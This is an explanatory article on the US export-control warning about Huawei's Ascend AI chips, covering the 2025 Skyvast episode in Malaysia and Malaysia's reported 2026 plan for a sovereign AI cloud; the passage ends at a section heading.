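# The US warning to Malaysia over using Huawei AI chips

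## What are Huawei's AI chips, and why does the United States have a say over them?

In September 2026 the Malaysian government was considering building a national AI project on Ascend 910C chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. US officials had warned in a public document in May 2025 that anyone who used these chips might be breaking American export rules, even if both the seller and the buyer were outside the United States. Malaysia's plan is less certain, because it comes from anonymous sources in a Bloomberg story of 7 September 2026, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). The sources put the project at 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) and did not know how many chips Malaysia would buy. If the purchase goes ahead, it will be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American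 ones.

### What the chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the arithmetic of AI models. A modern model is a very large collection of numbers, and a computer must do billions or trillions of multiplications and additions with them to produce an answer. A laptop's main processor can do this, but slowly, because it is designed to handle many kinds of instructions a few at a time. An accelerator is far less versatile but does thousands of simple calculations at once. Accelerators are used both for training, in which the computer adjusts the model's numbers by processing large amounts of data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers questions. For either job, operators of large data centres wire thousands of accelerators together.

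Ascend is Huawei's family of AI chips, designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. The Ascend 310 came out in 2018 and the Ascend 910 in August 2019. At launch, Huawei (2019) called the 910 the most powerful AI processor in the world and said it could perform 256 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work. The 910C, a later model that Malaysia was reportedly evaluating, became widely known in 2025, when Huawei began selling it inside a machine called the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. In the keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025) said the machine joins up to 384 of the chips and reaches 300,000 trillion operations a second. That is about 780 trillion per chip, roughly three times the speed of the 910, if both figures use the same number format. By September 2025 Huawei had installed more than 300 of these machines for over 20 customers.

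Huawei sells chips in such large groups to try to compensate for older manufacturing technology. Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said in the same speech that mainland China will lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time". A chip made with an older process does less work for its size and power use, so Huawei connects many of them closely enough to behave as one computer. Bloomberg reported that individual Huawei accelerators still trail those of the American company Nvidia by a wide margin.

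The newer Ascend 950 series is scarce. Xu told journalists on 17 September 2026 that the total supply of the inference version was not very large and that machines built on the training version were still in testing, according to a transcript on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). This is consistent with Bloomberg's sources, who said Malaysia was looking at the older 910C.

### Export controls, and how far they reach

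An export control is a government rule that limits what people may send abroad, to whom and for what purpose. Where such a rule applies, the sender needs official permission, called a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues most licences for civilian goods. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. AI accelerators are dual-use because the same chip can help to read hospital scans or plan a military operation. BIS's *Determine what is subject to the EAR* describes the roles of other agencies, including the State Department, which controls arms exports, and an office of the Treasury, which runs embargoes and financial sanctions.

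An item is "subject to the EAR" if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it, but many such items need no licence. According to BIS's introduction to the rules, whether an item needs one depends on its technical characteristics, destination, end user and end use. A chip that can be exported without a licence to a university in one country may need one to go to a military laboratory in another, and BIS would probably refuse it.

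American jurisdiction also does not stop at the American border. BIS's guide for foreign companies, *What is a reexport?*, lists several ways in which goods outside the United States can fall under the EAR:

- The item comes from the United States. It stays under the EAR when somebody ships it on from one foreign country to another, which BIS calls a re-export.
- The item is foreign but contains more than a set share of controlled American parts, normally 25% of its value and 10% for a few destinations. Suppose a German firm builds a machine worth €100,000 with €30,000 of American components that would themselves need a licence for the country where the buyer is. The German machine is then subject to the EAR.
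- The item is foreign and may contain nothing American, but its maker relied on certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant that is itself the product of such technology.

The guide describes the last of these narrowly, but BIS has since widened it considerably, and it is the one that matters for Malaysia. *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (Lim, 2025) reports that in its May 2025 warning, BIS alleged that the design and production of Ascend chips relied on American processes and equipment. Malaysia would import nothing from the United States, so the American claim to a say rests on how Huawei and its suppliers made the chips and on the company's history with BIS.

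### From the Entity List to a home market without Nvidia

On 16 May 2019, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other parties that Americans and others may supply only with a licence. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) also named 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon. The main reason it gives is a criminal indictment in New York, in which prosecutors charged Huawei on 13 counts and alleged, among other things, that the company had arranged for American goods, technology and banking services to reach Iran without permission. Officials from several departments can add a company to the list by majority vote, but must vote unanimously to remove it.

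After the listing, anyone sending Huawei an item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, needed a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. The Commerce Department at first eased the restrictions with temporary reprieves, and it had just granted the second, for 90 days, when Huawei launched the Ascend 910 that August. "We've already become used to living and working with entity list restrictions," Xu told reporters at the launch, according to Fortune (2019). The Entity List restricts what others may supply to Huawei, but a listing does not in itself forbid anyone to buy from the company.

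BIS next targeted China as a whole. On 7 October 2022, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking. Chinese customers could no longer buy the most capable accelerators without a licence. Chinese factories also lost free access to chipmaking equipment. BIS required a licence for supplies to any plant in China that made logic chips above a certain level of sophistication, and it again presumed denial for Chinese-owned plants. It also restricted what Americans could do to help such plants and extended the EAR to more foreign-made computing goods. Officials justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons development, military planning and surveillance of its own citizens. BIS tightened the rules several times in the following years, as companies designed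 slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits.

Nvidia lost the most in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had held about 95% of the market there before the controls, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). President Trump later agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, but by then the Chinese government was encouraging buyers to use domestic designs, led by Huawei's. Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, though he added that Nvidia's share is hard to count, according to the financial site 东方财富网 in *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达 中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026).

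Huang has for years come close to arguing that the controls created the competitor American officials now want to keep out of Malaysia. In May 2025 he called the controls a "failure", though Nvidia has a commercial stake in the question. The dates count against the strong version of the claim. Huawei published its planned specifications for the Ascend 910 in October 2018, seven months before the Entity Listing, so it was already building accelerators while it could still buy American ones. The controls then cleared much of the home market for Huawei and gave the Chinese government a strong reason to back a domestic supplier. They have also held Huawei back. Xu said in the same remarks that Ascend production falls far short of Chinese demand, so the company has no plan for a full push overseas, although it has tested and supplied very small quantities in a few countries that badly wanted them.

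### What Washington wants, and where Malaysia stands

Even very small numbers of Huawei AI chips worry American officials because of what happened in telecommunications. Huawei became the world's largest maker of network equipment, and by the time the US government began pressing other countries to exclude it, many of their phone companies had built networks around its products and faced large bills for replacing them. The Trump administration wants to avoid a repeat in AI data centres, so its officials have been promoting American AI hardware abroad. According to Bloomberg, they are working on packages of hardware, software and applications for poorer countries, possibly with US government financing. They are also preparing a counterbid in Egypt, where Huawei hopes to build a data centre for the government. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI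 power* (2025) described the White House as working to prevent Beijing from capturing foreign AI markets.

The comparison with telecommunications is reasonable but not exact. Huawei sells its accelerators with its own programming tools, and engineers who have written and tuned software for one company's chips have to redo part of that work to switch to another's, so a first order can lead to later ones. But a phone network has to cover a country, whereas a government can run Huawei chips in one building and Nvidia chips in another.

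Malaysia would like to keep that freedom. It has one of the world's fastest-growing clusters of AI data centres, largely because of projects by American firms, and is an important market for Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. Investors have committed nearly $100 billion to its data centres since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia also signed a trade agreement with the United States in 2025. But China has been its largest trading partner since 2009, and Huawei's ties with the Malaysian state go well beyond telephone equipment. In July 2026, Malaysia's national cybersecurity agency signed a memorandum with Huawei on cryptography and on AI in defence networks in front of Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government* (2026).

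Malaysian ministers present working with both the United States and China as settled policy. "We do not need to choose sides," Saifuddin Nasution bin Ismail, the home affairs minister, said at a conference in Kuala Lumpur two weeks after the American warning of May 2025. His reasons were mostly practical, as Confino (2025) reported in *Malaysia will work with both the U.S. and China in developing AI*. Malaysia cannot yet develop much of this technology itself, so it wants to learn from both countries and buy whatever suits its needs and budget, and having two suppliers gives it more room to negotiate. The trade ministry had stated the same position more diplomatically a week earlier, speaking of neutrality and a multilateral order centred on the World Trade Organization, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025).

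The policy is easiest to follow when neither power objects to what Malaysia buys from the other. The Malaysian and US governments disagree about whether using Huawei's chips is a commercial or a security decision. Anwar's administration regards it as purely commercial, according to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources. A State Department spokesperson, responding to the same story without mentioning Huawei or China, said untrusted suppliers were a "potent threat" to critical infrastructure and national security.

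## What did Washington tell Malaysia, and when?

The US warning in the headlines of September 2026 was guidance that BIS had published on 13 May 2025 for people and companies everywhere. According to Bloomberg, US officials have also raised Huawei with the Malaysian government in private, but neither side has published what they said. No US agency appears to have issued a public warning about Huawei's AI chips to Malaysia alone.

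### The guidance of 13 May 2025

BIS gave the warning in its three-page *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which said that advanced Chinese AI chips were "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls" and that using them therefore "risks violating" the same controls. General Prohibition 10 is an older American rule against dealing in an item that one knows is connected with an export violation. BIS reasoned that Huawei and its suppliers probably needed American licences to design and make the chips, and that chips made without those licences were connected with a violation before anyone bought or used them.

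BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D (the last misspelled as "Ascent") in what it called an illustrative list. The warning also covers any other chip developed or produced by a company that is based in China or has a Chinese parent company, if the chip meets the US performance thresholds for advanced AI chips, a category called 3A090. It would therefore probably apply to newer Huawei models such as the Ascend 950.

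The prohibition, which BIS quoted in a footnote, covers ordering, buying, financing, storing, transporting and servicing an item as well as using it. It could therefore apply to a bank that lent money for the chips or a contractor that maintained them.

BIS said it was "notifying all persons and companies in the United States and abroad". It did not mention Malaysia or any other country where a buyer might be, and it did not discuss governments as customers. These omissions matter little for Malaysia's project because BIS was addressing companies abroad, and Bloomberg's sources say the government has chosen Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked telecommunications company, as the main operator.

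BIS also told these readers that, before buying or using such a chip, they should ask the supplier to confirm that BIS had authorised both the transfer of the production technology from the chip's designer to the factory and the transfer of the finished chip from the factory back to the designer or another supplier. A Malaysian buyer of the 910C would in effect be asking Huawei whether the US had authorised the chip's production. Huawei is unlikely to be able to confirm this convincingly, because since 2019 BIS has presumed that it will refuse licences for supplies to the company.

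The guidance has one exception. BIS promised not to act against anyone who obtains a chip solely to find out what it can do, for example by taking it apart. Malaysian engineers could presumably test a single 910C under that exception, but it would not cover a national AI service.

BIS probably also had a legal purpose in naming the chips. General Prohibition 10 applies to people who know of a violation, and a company whose lawyers have read BIS's list will find it harder to claim ignorance. A general notice can inform buyers in every country at once, which may be one reason BIS did not write to governments separately.

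Most of that day's news concerned American chips. BIS released the guidance with *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), a press release announcing that it would rescind a regulation restricting sales of American AI chips to much of the world, including Malaysia. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, instead promised to share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries". The administration would therefore drop a planned limit on Malaysia's purchases from Nvidia, but it warned against buying from Huawei.

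The press release introduced two other notices, one on the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models and one on smuggling. Some coverage confused these with the Huawei warning. For example, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) gave the use of American chips for Chinese models as a reason for the Huawei notice, but a separate notice covered that.

### The words BIS removed

BIS soon changed the press release. In the first version, BIS said that the warning applied to the use of Ascend chips "anywhere in the world". Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted on 16 May that BIS had published an updated release. The version now on the bureau's website is still dated 13 May but no longer contains the phrase. BIS now describes its action as "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

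News reports differ on how strongly the first version was worded. The earliest, Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025), was published on the day of the announcement and reported the Commerce Department as stating that such use "violates" the controls. Gan's CNN article, *US and China are already feuding again after unexpected trade truce*, quoted the line as "would violate". The Japan Times also used "would violate" and added that the department had meant to make clear that using the chips was a breach.

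A later Bloomberg story, which Taipei Times (2025) ran on 21 May, used the weaker "could violate", and CGTN wrote "may violate". The same-day report is the best evidence of the original wording, and two others support it, so the first announcement almost certainly stated outright that using the chips broke the law. "Could violate" fairly describes the guidance and the press release after BIS revised it.

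The change came after the United States and China had agreed to a truce in their trade war in Geneva earlier in May. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China cut its own to 10%, as Lim reported. The two sides gave themselves 90 days to negotiate a broader deal. China's Commerce Ministry said the chip warning had seriously undermined what they had agreed, and that it had raised the matter with American officials through their trade consultation channel, according to Gan.

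BIS may have dropped the phrase to save the truce, but none of these reports quotes a US official giving a reason. The ministry's statement of 19 May cannot have caused the change, because it came afterwards and referred to it. Earlier complaints or private talks could have.

A more mundane possibility is that BIS was correcting a press release that went further than the guidance it summarised. The new sentence in the release is almost word for word the opening of the guidance. Both explanations could be true, since a complaint from China might have led officials to reread the release.

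The revision changed the claim in one respect, by making it matter how a particular chip was made. If using an Ascend chip only *risks* violating American law, rather than always violating it, a buyer might in principle show that the necessary licences existed. The guidance allows for that, since BIS wrote of a presumption and told buyers how to check.

However, the change made almost no practical difference to buyers in Malaysia. BIS appears to have revised the press release but not the guidance. Taipei Times wrote that the department had "tweaked" its guidance, but Akin Gump recorded only a new press release, and the firm's summary of the guidance matches the current text on the named chips, the presumption and the advice to buyers. In that text, BIS still threatens companies abroad with penalties.

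Lawyers still treated the warning as global after the revision. On 19 May, another law firm, Crowell, told clients in *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) that the three Ascend models were off limits to everyone, American or not. This is firmer than BIS's own wording, perhaps because law firms have good reason to be cautious for their clients.

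The Chinese government also said the substance had not changed, although it had an interest in continuing to complain. Its Commerce Ministry acknowledged the "adjustment" in wording but said the measures were still discriminatory and distorted the market. Two days later, according to Gan, it warned that any organisation or individual that helped implement the American measures might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A Malaysian company could therefore face legal threats from the United States if it bought Huawei's chips and from China if it refused them because of the American guidance.

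### What Bloomberg reported in September 2026

Bloomberg's story of 7 September 2026 brought the warning back into the news. According to the text in Deccan Chronicle, Bloomberg wrote that President Trump's team had "explicitly warned the world last year" that using the 910C could violate US export regulations, which matches the guidance. The story also said people had been warned "not to buy" the hardware. That is blunter than anything BIS wrote but reasonable, since the prohibition covers buying.

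Other outlets repeated the story with small changes. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) widened the warning to "Chinese chips" in general. TNW's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* said it applied to use "anywhere", close to the phrase that BIS had deleted sixteen months earlier. A reader of these pieces could easily think that Washington had sent Malaysia a new warning about this purchase, though Bloomberg did not report one.

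The only US statement that Bloomberg's story attributed to a named department came from a State Department spokesperson, who called Malaysia an important partner and said untrusted suppliers can be "manipulated, disrupted or controlled by authoritarian regimes". The passages Bloomberg quoted did not mention export rules, General Prohibition 10 or penalties. The spokesperson's argument was about whom to trust with important systems, and it would apply equally if Huawei had made its chips without American technology.

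Bloomberg reported an even milder comment from an unnamed US official. Asked about the administration's discussions with Malaysia, the official said that American technology is unmatched and that promoting AI exports is a top priority. The story attributes no statement to BIS or the Commerce Department.

The account of the two governments' private talks comes from anonymous sources, who say US officials told their Malaysian counterparts they were worried about Huawei hardware handling intelligence, including sensitive information from foreign governments. The concern is plausible, because the planned system would hold military and intelligence data, and a government that shares secrets with Malaysia would want to know whose machines process them. The concern also gives the US government a reason to object even if its claim under the export rules is weak.

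The same sources described a commercial grievance. Telekom Malaysia won its role through a public tender, but some members of Trump's team were frustrated that American companies had not had enough opportunity to compete. Malaysia was discussing a second tender in which Nvidia and others could compete more directly.

Bloomberg also reported that the United States had "privately lambasted" Malaysia in 2025 over a similar issue. This is the closest the story comes to describing a direct warning, but Bloomberg did not say who delivered the rebuke, to whom or in what words, and did not attribute the claim to any source. It linked the rebuke to May 2025, when a Malaysian deputy minister announced a system running on Huawei chips and her office retracted the remarks a day later. This suggests that American officials complained about the announcement, but whether they threatened penalties is unknown.

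No Malaysian official confirmed any of this. The Prime Minister's Office, which oversees the national security council, did not respond to Bloomberg, and neither did the Ministry of Digital, Telekom Malaysia, Huawei, Nvidia or its American rival AMD.

The coverage that followed added little independent evidence. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, reported the next day that nobody had announced a choice of supplier. TNW said it had not verified Bloomberg's report, but ended by claiming that Malaysia's direction was now "on the record". That overstates the evidence, because only anonymous sources had described Malaysia's leaning.

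### Has Washington warned Malaysia in particular?

The nearest public precedent is from December 2024, five months before the BIS guidance, when the US ambassador to Malaysia, Edgard Kagan, said the country should stay with trusted technology and vendors for its 5G mobile network (Free Malaysia Today, *Stick to trusted 5G tech, says US envoy*, 2024). He argued that a network built on trusted suppliers made Malaysia attractive to high-tech industries. The State Department used much the same language in September 2026, so American diplomats seem to have carried the argument over from 5G to AI. But Kagan was not talking about AI chips, and he was giving advice on Malaysia's reputation rather than describing a breach of American law.

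American officials and politicians speaking specifically about Malaysia and AI chips have mostly worried about the smuggling of American chips through Malaysia to China, rather than the use of Huawei chips. In 2025 the Trump administration pressed the Malaysian authorities to crack down on this smuggling, according to the Taipei Times.

That October, the Republican senator Tom Cotton wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the same subject. Cotton (2025) called Malaysia a "high-risk transshipment point" but credited its officials with beginning to act. He proposed helping them screen the owners of new data centres for links to the Chinese Communist Party, and fitting chips bound for Malaysia with software that makes them harder to divert. He hoped the country's data centres would run on American technology, but he did not mention Huawei.

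The United States is trying to stop smugglers from moving Nvidia chips from Malaysia to China. It is also trying to discourage Malaysia from buying Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese AI chip. These are separate issues, so a Malaysian promise to stop the smuggling would not settle the dispute over Huawei.

The Commerce Department, the State Department, the White House and the US embassy in Kuala Lumpur appear to have made no further public statement on Malaysia and Huawei's AI chips between Bloomberg's story of 7 September 2026 and early December. Bloomberg's sources had said that officials from Malaysia's national security council would travel to Washington later in September to discuss the issue, but no American account of such a meeting has appeared.

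The two governments have been in contact about other chip rules. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Malaysia was asking Washington to explain new restrictions on AI chips and looking into claims that chips had been re-exported from Malaysia. The minister concerned said the government would notify 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once Washington had officially communicated them.

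In November the Malaysian government was waiting for an official communication before it instructed companies. The May 2025 guidance was a notice to the whole world, so if Washington never followed it with a formal message about Huawei, Malaysian ministers could say that nobody had officially told them not to buy the chips. That argument would give a company little protection, because BIS warned companies abroad directly, whether or not their governments passed the warning on.

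The United States may still object, despite its public silence. Officials may prefer to negotiate in private while Malaysia is still deciding, particularly if a second tender could give Nvidia the contract. BIS said in the guidance that it would update its list of chips as needed. It appears not to have updated the list or withdrawn the guidance, so the Ascend 910C is still listed.

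## How did Malaysia respond to the first warning in 2025?

The Malaysian government does not appear to have replied directly to the BIS guidance of 13 May 2025, and its statements the following week were inconsistent. On 19 May a deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei's Ascend chips. On 20 May her office withdrew her remarks about Huawei, and on 21 May the trade ministry said the government had no part in the project.

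### Skyvast and its agreement with Huawei

Skyvast, the Malaysian technology firm behind the project, is private and the government owns no share of it, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*.

Skyvast did have political support. In November 2024 it signed a joint venture to build an $11 billion technology park in the northern state of Perlis, with room for a very large AI data centre that would run off the national grid. Fahmi Fadzil, the communications minister, attended the signing, called the park a "game-changer" and promised his ministry's help, according to MIDA's *Bandar Teknologi Maju Perlis to offer over 2,000 jobs in technology fields* (2024). Two months later a Perlis state body exchanged a memorandum with the joint venture for a 600-acre site, according to MIDA's *Bandar Teknologi Maju Perlis set to drive digital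 economy growth* (2025).

Skyvast's memorandum with Huawei followed in April 2025. It was one of six that Malaysian and Chinese organisations exchanged in Kuala Lumpur in front of the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, and the governor of China's Guangxi region. According to the digital ministry's press release, *Malaysia-China Groups Synergise To Advance Digital Technologies* (2025), the two companies would use Ascend chips and Huawei's servers, cloud software and networking equipment to create a "sovereign AI cloud", meaning AI computing that stays in Malaysia under Malaysian law. Skyvast would find customers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

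Huawei's own press release, which News Hub Asia ran as *Huawei Malaysia forms AI collaborations with local players*, was vaguer about the commitment. It said only that the companies would "jointly promote" the cloud, but added that this would be the first deployment of Ascend chips outside the Chinese market. Neither release gives a number of chips, a price or a delivery date. A memorandum of this kind normally records an intention without obliging anyone to buy.

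A Malaysian ministry had therefore publicized a plan to use Ascend chips about a month before BIS warned against using them. At that point, nobody in the government had an obvious reason to keep the plan quiet.

### 19 May: the launch

Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, launched the "Strategic AI Infrastructure" on 19 May, six days after the BIS guidance. She presented it as a state project, calling it "a national declaration" and a "strategic national asset" and describing the work as part of her ministry's core mandate, according to The Vibes' *Malaysia launches strategic AI infrastructure with global ambition* (2025). She also thanked Skyvast, Huawei and the Chinese chip-testing company Leadyo for choosing Malaysia as the pilot country.

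The system would run a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *Malaysia Launches Region's First Sovereign Full-Stack AI Infrastructure* (2025), from the state news agency Bernama, described the model as open-source, so Skyvast could probably have installed it without DeepSeek's involvement, although Bloomberg wrote that DeepSeek would make the model available to Malaysia, which sounds like an agreement between the two. Bernama listed the Prime Minister's Office and Teo's ministry among the first users.

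Only one server, the AlterMatic DT250, existed on the day of the launch. It held eight AI chips, which the communications ministry identified as Huawei Ascends, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs*. The headline figure of 3,000 by 2026 was a plan that Skyvast and Leadyo announced at the same event.

News reports differ on what the 3,000 were. Bernama reported 3,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), a common name for AI chips, and The Vibes reported 3,000 chips. Bloomberg quoted Teo's prepared remarks as promising 3,000 "units" of Huawei's main AI product, which Free Malaysia Today reported as 3,000 servers. At eight chips to a server, 3,000 servers would need 24,000 chips.

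The budget supports the smaller figure. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* reported that $60 million of the total was for the chips, which Skyvast would install in stages of 500, 2,000 and 3,000. The $60 million works out to $20,000 per chip for 3,000 chips but only $2,500 per chip for 24,000, which seems far too little for a high-end accelerator.

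Even at full size, the system would have been modest. Huawei's largest Ascend machine at the time joined 384 chips, so 3,000 chips would make about eight such machines. Oracle, the American cloud company, was planning a cluster in Malaysia with room for up to 131,000 Nvidia chips, according to the news site Domino Theory.

Teo did not say which Ascend model the project would use. Nobody had publicly identified the 2025 chip as the 910C, although TNW wrote in September 2026 that "the same chip is back on the table".

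### 20 May: Sacks's post and the retraction

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, shared reports of the speech on X. "As I've been warning, the full Chinese stack is here," he wrote, meaning that a country outside China was about to run Chinese models on Chinese chips. He added that the administration had dropped the Biden-era limits on exports of American chips "just in time", and that American AI technology had to be "unleashed to compete".

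Sacks was using Malaysia to defend a decision in Washington. In the text that Domino Theory reproduced, he did not accuse Malaysia of breaking American law, mention the BIS guidance or ask the Malaysian government to do anything. Still, he was a senior White House adviser, and he had singled out the project within about a day of its launch.

When Bloomberg contacted Teo's office on Tuesday 20 May, the office said it was retracting her remarks on Huawei. It gave no reason, according to the Taipei Times version of Bloomberg's story. Developing Telecoms reported that the retraction came shortly after Sacks's post, but Bloomberg's own account does not give the order of the two events.

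Somebody also seems to have edited the news coverage. In Bernama's current report, Teo describes the first deployment of "chips and servers" outside China, with a gap in the text where a company's name would fit. The report also quotes Leadyo's chief executive, Zhang Yifeng, as saying that "companies like Leadyo Systems" had chosen Malaysia, but an earlier summary of the story, preserved in w.media's *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US* (2025), has him saying "we, and even Huawei". The Vibes' article has changed too. A copy on the news app Newswav includes a sentence about Ascend servers and 3,000 chips that is missing from the version on The Vibes' own site. It is not known who made these changes or whether anyone in government asked for them.

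A Huawei representative then told Bloomberg that the company had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. Lim reported that Huawei confirmed this to Fortune.

Huawei's denial is hard to reconcile with the communications ministry's statement that the first server contained eight Ascends, but both could be true. The server did not carry Huawei's name. Leadyo or another company could have bought the chips in China and brought them to Malaysia, or Huawei could have lent them. The ministry could also have been wrong about the chips. Huawei denied only past sales, and did not disown the memorandum with Skyvast or rule out selling the other 3,000.

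### 21 May: the trade ministry's statement

On Wednesday the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), which deals with Washington on chips, issued a statement titled *AI-Powered Government Infrastructure Must Go Through Appropriate Due Diligence* (2025). MITI said that the government had not "developed, endorsed, or coordinated" the project, and that it was not part of any agreement between governments or any national technology programme. The ministry referred to "public statements" about the launch without naming Teo.

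MITI was right that the project was privately owned. Skyvast was a private company, the memorandum was between two companies, and no report mentions a government budget or tender for the chips. MITI's claim that the government had not endorsed the project is much harder to accept. A deputy minister had launched it in her official capacity, another ministry had publicised the memorandum, and the Prime Minister's Office was on the list of first users. According to CRN Asia, Skyvast planned to reserve half of the computing power for the public sector. It would be fairer to say that parts of the government had endorsed the project before MITI had examined it.

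The statement supports that reading. MITI said any AI infrastructure for government use would have to pass legal, operational and "reputational" checks, which implies that this project had not passed them.

MITI worded its position on American law carefully. It promised full compliance with "all applicable export control laws" and with "emerging guidance from global regulatory authorities". The second phrase could easily refer to the BIS guidance, then eight days old. But MITI did not say that it considered American rules on Chinese chips "applicable" in Malaysia, and it gave special weight to rules based on multilateral principles, a description that does not fit a unilateral American measure. It also reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right" to set its own policies. The ministry did not tell Skyvast to stop or say that using Ascend chips would be wrong.

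### American pressure or a private project oversold?

Some Trump administration officials saw the retreat as proof that the BIS guidance worked as a deterrent, according to unnamed sources in a September 2026 Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle. The timing is consistent with that view. Malaysia also had a lot to lose that month. It had been negotiating with Washington over tariffs and chip exports since 6 May, and a delegation was there again the following week, according to Domino Theory. Free Malaysia Today reported that the administration was also considering new limits on sales of American chips to countries it suspected of letting them through to China, including Malaysia.

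The other explanation is that Teo had presented a company's business plan as national policy, and that her colleagues would have corrected her whatever Washington thought. This fits the ownership of Skyvast and the wording of the MITI statement, but it fits the retraction less well, because the sensitive part was the supplier. If the mistake had been to call a private project national, her office would have withdrawn that claim, but it withdrew her remarks on Huawei instead. The edited news reports follow the same pattern. Bernama's still describes the system as the country's "first complete national AI infrastructure", and The Vibes' still calls it a "strategic national asset".

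In a written reply to parliament on 31 July 2025, MITI later said it was clarifying its position to prevent misinformation and to address "sensitivities surrounding current geopolitical issues", according to Bernama's *Huawei AI Chip Project A Private Sector Initiative, Not Govt Backed*. Most likely, then, Teo oversold a private project and the government corrected her within a day because it feared the American reaction.

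It is less clear whether American officials pressed Malaysia to withdraw Teo's remarks, because Bloomberg did not say when the private American rebuke came. A record of a call from an American official before her office withdrew them would be strong evidence of direct pressure. If the complaint came afterwards, Malaysian officials were acting on their own reading of the risk. It would also help to know who cleared Teo's speech. If the Prime Minister's Office or MITI had approved it, the account of a deputy minister getting ahead of her government would be wrong.

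Neither kind of evidence would show that the guidance in particular worried Malaysia, because the tariff talks and the supply of Nvidia chips were at stake in the same week. The retreat is also weak evidence of deterrence, because the government withdrew a statement but is not known to have cancelled an order, and Huawei said the government had not bought any Ascend chips.

### What became of the project

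Whether Skyvast went on to install the chips would be a better test of the warning's effect. There seem to be no reports of a rollout and no announcement that Skyvast cancelled it. Just after the MITI statement, Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia's MITI says govt not involved in AI project* noted that Skyvast might also continue the project with another supplier's chips.

The parliamentary reply of July 2025 is the latest official statement. Opposition member Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal had asked how the government reviewed the use of Huawei chips in AI projects. MITI answered that private companies choose their own AI technology and that these choices "are not subject to government control". It did not say which technology Skyvast had chosen.

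In the same reply, MITI described a new directive introduced in response to concern about smuggling. Since 14 July, it has required companies to notify MITI before they export advanced AI chips or move them through Malaysia. Two months after the American warning, Malaysia had tightened its rules on chips leaving the country, as Washington had asked, but companies were still free to install Huawei chips.

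The full 3,000 chips probably never arrived. According to Xu, Huawei had supplied very few Ascend chips abroad by autumn 2026, and a completed national system in Malaysia would have been hard to keep secret, though a smaller installation could have gone unnoticed. If Skyvast did drop Huawei, the cause could equally have been the American warning, Huawei's shortage of chips, a lack of money or a lack of customers.

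### What is different in 2026

The government would find it much harder to disown the plan Bloomberg reported in September 2026. The 2 billion ringgit project is the state's own and about three times the size of Skyvast's. MITI could not call it a private initiative with the state-linked Telekom Malaysia as its main operator.

The government has also said far less publicly in 2026. No minister is known to have confirmed that Huawei is under consideration, whereas in 2025 a deputy minister announced the chips at a public event, apparently before the trade ministry had checked the plan. TNW is right that "this time the government is not distancing itself", but the government has not yet made a public statement that it would have to retract if it chose another supplier over the 910C.

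## What is Malaysia thinking of buying, and why from Huawei?

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim, who is also finance minister, announced a 2 billion ringgit "Sovereign AI Cloud" when he presented the 2026 budget to parliament on 10 October 2025. Malaysia's interest in using Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a national AI system is known only from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Bloomberg did not mention the budget item, but the system it described matches it in sum and purpose, so the two are almost certainly the same project.

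### The sovereign AI project

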